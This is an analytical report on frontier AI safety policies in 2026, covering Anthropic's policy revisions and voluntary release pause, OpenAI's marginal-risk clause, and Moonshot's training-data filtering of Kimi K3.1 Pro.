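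In February, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method that could find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. Anthropic itself ran the comparison and decided that the system had passed. If the comparison was fair, this is a real improvement, because Anthropic can run such a system at any time instead of waiting for volunteers to report weaknesses.

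An outside reviewer could check judgements like this one. The policy describes a demanding review in which experts with no financial interest in Anthropic read a report with almost no redactions and publish their criticisms. The Trust approves the reviewers and can request a review. But Anthropic must arrange one only when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. A serious failure of the biological classifiers would not by itself require a review.

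The policy also calls for a third party to check Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but the check covers procedure, not outcomes. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its report on time without considering whether the safeguards it described were adequate.

### Revisions since February

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months.

| Version | Effective in 2026 | Main changes |
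|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research, and states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the research threshold again, requires public notice of redactions, and guarantees fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

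Version 3.4 was still current in mid-November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) examined how Anthropic was applying it. The revisions have had mixed effects. For example, giving the Trust a say over reviewers strengthened outside scrutiny, while showing the full reports to fewer employees left fewer people able to object from inside.

Whether a company's models cross the research threshold can depend heavily on how it is defined. They can cross it by doubling the pace of AI progress, if automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase. In version 3.4, Anthropic added an amendment, effective 8 July, that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reviewed the relevant part of Anthropic's August Risk Report and calculated an acceleration of 1.97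 times from the unredacted figures. According to Zinner, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

No public evidence suggests that the July amendment changed the outcome. But the estimate was so close to 2 that a small change in wording could have affected the outcome, and the company that would have to act on the result also wrote the definition.

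On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day, it disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The statements are compatible because the second concerned the company's overall rate of progress rather than a particular model. However, it is unclear whether Anthropic must now arrange an external review, since that duty applies to reports on a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

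Anthropic then went further than its written commitments appear to require. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's recent steps as voluntary and said he hoped to formalise them over time. He still opposes a general halt to AI development. In NIST's terms, the pause avoids the risk of the releases it holds back. It also means that a company can be more cautious than its written safety policy suggests. Because the pause is voluntary, however, Anthropic is free to end it.

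EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the October roadmap also includes Anthropic's planned policy framework on the pace of AI research, to go with safeguards on individual models.

### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk already present from everyone else's. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards on this basis. The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. OpenAI may then require less of itself in that area, on three conditions:

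- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI had not announced any use of the clause by early December 2026. Because the second condition requires an announcement, this is some evidence that OpenAI has not used it. It is weaker evidence about whether rivals' behaviour has affected OpenAI's decisions, because the Safety Advisory Group can also consider rivals when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. One factor in that decision is the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards. The three conditions don't apply there, so OpenAI could find a weaker safeguard sufficient partly because a rival's model was already available,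 without formally lowering its requirements.

Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised vagueness, which makes safeguard standards easier to lower. A company that has promised to "sufficiently minimize" the risk may be able to accept weaker safeguards without amending its promise, whereas one that has promised to block 95 per cent of attacks has to amend its promise before it can accept 90 per cent.

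Anthropic's policy also has a place for marginal risk, but with different controls.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A rival has a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic finds that risk across the industry is high and relies partly on its own small share to justify going ahead |
| What the company may do | Lower the safeguards it requires | Continue development or deployment |
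| What it must disclose | The change, and evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's | How it compares with rivals, how this affected its decision, the benefits of proceeding, and its efforts to get governments to act |
| Special approval | None named in the clause | The board and the Trust, if the argument plays a major role |

Anthropic has also made two promises that depend on its competitors' progress and safeguards. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall standard and delay its own models until it does. If it has a clear lead, it will delay its models until it either has a strong safety argument for them or loses the lead. Neither promise covers the most likely case, a close race in which some competitors are careful and others are not. In that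 case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

OpenAI may drop the marginal-risk clause when it rewrites its Preparedness Framework. It announced the rewrite in August, saying that it would bring together its safeguards for training and deployment and that it intended to involve outside organisations. When OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 version. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. It did not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December.

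### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of deployment safeguards

The marginal-risk argument is most persuasive when the rival model has downloadable weights, because an attacker who fails against a hosted model can run a private copy of the rival, where no developer can monitor or ban them.

A developer can still change such a model's abilities by changing its training data. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The weights became public on 4 November, and a month later the model led open-weight models on an independent index, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

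Filtering works on every copy of the model, including those that Moonshot will never see. It lowered the model's test score from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous Kimi model had scored only 33 per cent, so filtering removed about a sixth of the increase. It also takes the same skill from defenders and attackers, since Moonshot can't restore it for vetted users alone. Someone with enough data and computing power could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

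In NIST's terms, the filter is a modest mitigation, and Moonshot can't strengthen it in copies people already have. OpenAI's framework lists releasing a model's weights as a change that can require new reports on capabilities and safeguards. If the weights will be public, the framework says testers should retrain the model as an attacker might.

The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro would not automatically allow OpenAI to weaken its cyber safeguards. A high score on one hacking test does not prove that a model has reached OpenAI's High threshold, and it is much weaker evidence that it has reached Critical. If Kimi did reach the High threshold, its release might support adjusting the safeguards on OpenAI's High models, but it would give little support for adjusting Astra's.

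If OpenAI confirmed a match, the third condition would offer little protection. Almost any monitored service is more protective than a file people can run privately, so OpenAI could remove most of its classifiers and still meet that condition. Protection would then depend entirely on the first condition, that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI would judge that itself.

The answer depends on how many attackers would switch to an open-weight model. Suppose 100 people want help with the same attack, and an open-weight model is as capable as the hosted one and never refuses. The table shows how many would get help if the hosted model's safeguards stopped 95 per cent of the attackers who tried it, and how many would if the company relaxed those safeguards to stop only half.

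| Attackers able to use the open-weight model | Get help, strong hosted safeguards | Get help, relaxed hosted safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 43 | 70 |
| 0 | 5 | 50 |

If everyone can switch to the rival model, the hosted safeguards achieve nothing against this attack and only inconvenience legitimate users. If 40 can, relaxing the safeguards raises the number who get help by more than 60 per cent. Many people lack the hardware or skill to run a large model, though they could avoid much of that difficulty by renting access from a company that hosts it without classifiers. A developer making this argument therefore needs evidence about what attackers do, as well as evidence that the rival model exists.

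### Who sets the baseline

The argument for judging a developer by its marginal risk is that this is the part of the risk the developer controls. OpenAI can't recall the weights of Moonshot's Kimi. If OpenAI blocks a request that Kimi would answer, it delays security teams but does very little to hinder criminals. NIST's draft on misuse takes the same approach to measuring added risk.

The objection is that the baseline consists largely of other developers' decisions, and every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If five companies in turn each add 10 per cent to the existing risk because they judge that increase not meaningful, the total rises by 61 per cent, yet each company can truthfully say that its own contribution was small.

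OpenAI's third condition partly prevents such a spiral. If two companies had the same clause and one blocked 95 per cent of attacks while the other blocked 90, the first could move down towards 90 but not below it. The second could not then cite the first to justify going lower, because the first would still be more protective. However, every careful company could still move towards the level of the least careful one, which for open-weight models can be close to no enforceable protection.

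A developer also influences its rivals by example. Amodei argues that good practices spread through competition for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies soon take more interest in those practices. If this influence is as strong as he believes, a company that relaxes its safeguards probably makes it easier for others to do the same. A marginal-risk calculation omits this effect if it treats rivals' behaviour as fixed.

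Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a particular safeguard is worthwhile, but a poor basis for deciding that the risk of a release is acceptable. NIST's definition of residual risk does not subtract the harm that other companies' models could cause. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard because of Kimi, it would accept more risk from its own model, even if the world became no more dangerous.

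A company can report both the absolute risk its models pose and how much they add to the total risk. Anthropic's policy requires it to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. OpenAI could include the same requirement in its rewritten framework. It could also require board approval for any use of the marginal-risk clause and set a date on which the lower safeguard would expire unless the company renewed it.
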